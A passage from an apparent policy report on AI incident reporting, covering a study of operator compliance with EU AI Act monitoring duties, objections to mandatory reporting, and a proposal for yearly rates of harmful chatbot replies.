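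### Do real incidents trigger the legal duties?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, checked 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for signs that operators had followed the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and removed scams, misinformation and other cases of deliberate misuse. They then used software to search the reports for keywords related to duties such as monitoring and notification.

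The study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires in 77.1% of the incidents. Operators' own monitoring revealed only 24 incidents (5%). Operators suspended, recalled or withdrew the system in 57.5% of cases, typically after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure.

These percentages don't measure how often companies broke the law. Article 72 did not apply during most of the period, many of the incidents happened outside Europe, and a journalist has little reason to mention a company's monitoring plan. The 5% is probably too low, because a company that quietly finds and fixes a fault may never appear in the news.

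In the study, operators appeared to comply at least partly with Article 72 in 87.5% of the incidents they had detected themselves and in 5.3% of the rest. Much of this gap follows from how the researchers defined compliance, since they counted the method of detection as one sign of it. The comparison therefore can't show that monitoring makes operators more responsible in other ways.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

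Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that people often fail to report incidents, such as reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it. Under-reporting is tolerable when the aim is to notice a pattern, as in the hospital example above, but it makes rates and trends unreliable. The problem is worst for hidden harms. A collision leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, whereas a chatbot company may never learn that a user went to hospital. In such cases, requiring companies to report harm does little unless they are also required to look for it.

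Regulators could also receive far more reports than they can read. If OpenAI had to report every user who showed signs of suicidal planning, it would file more than a million reports a week, going by its own estimates. The US government expects its mandatory cyberattack reporting system to cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the savings may well be larger. But Sidhu and colleagues note that minor incidents can add up to serious harm, so regulators should not ignore them altogether. A regulator could ask for full reports of deaths and serious injuries and only a yearly count of everything else.

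Companies reasonably fear liability. The European Commission has tried to reduce this fear by stating that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may not stop a victim's lawyer from using the facts in the report. Full immunity would go too far, since it could leave families like the Raines without a remedy. Aviation rules offer a better compromise, because they protect a pilot who reports a mistake from the regulator's penalty but still let passengers sue the airline. AI laws could protect employees in the same way.

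The objection about definitions is the most serious for the harms in this report's cases. People filling in an incident form generally have to state when something happened and who was hurt. Neither is clear for the hospital cost score, whose bias appeared only in averages. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether harm that one model spreads across many people is one incident or many. They also observe that the European Commission's template covers harm to users, while the people harmed by a decision tool are seldom its users.

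California's rules for self-driving cars avoid much of this problem. Companies must report each collision within ten days and the miles their cars drove once a year, so anyone can calculate a collision rate. A similar rule for chatbots would require companies to report deaths and serious injuries promptly. It would also require them to report each year how often a random sample of replies was harmful and how many conversations the sample represents. None of the laws in the table requires this yearly report.
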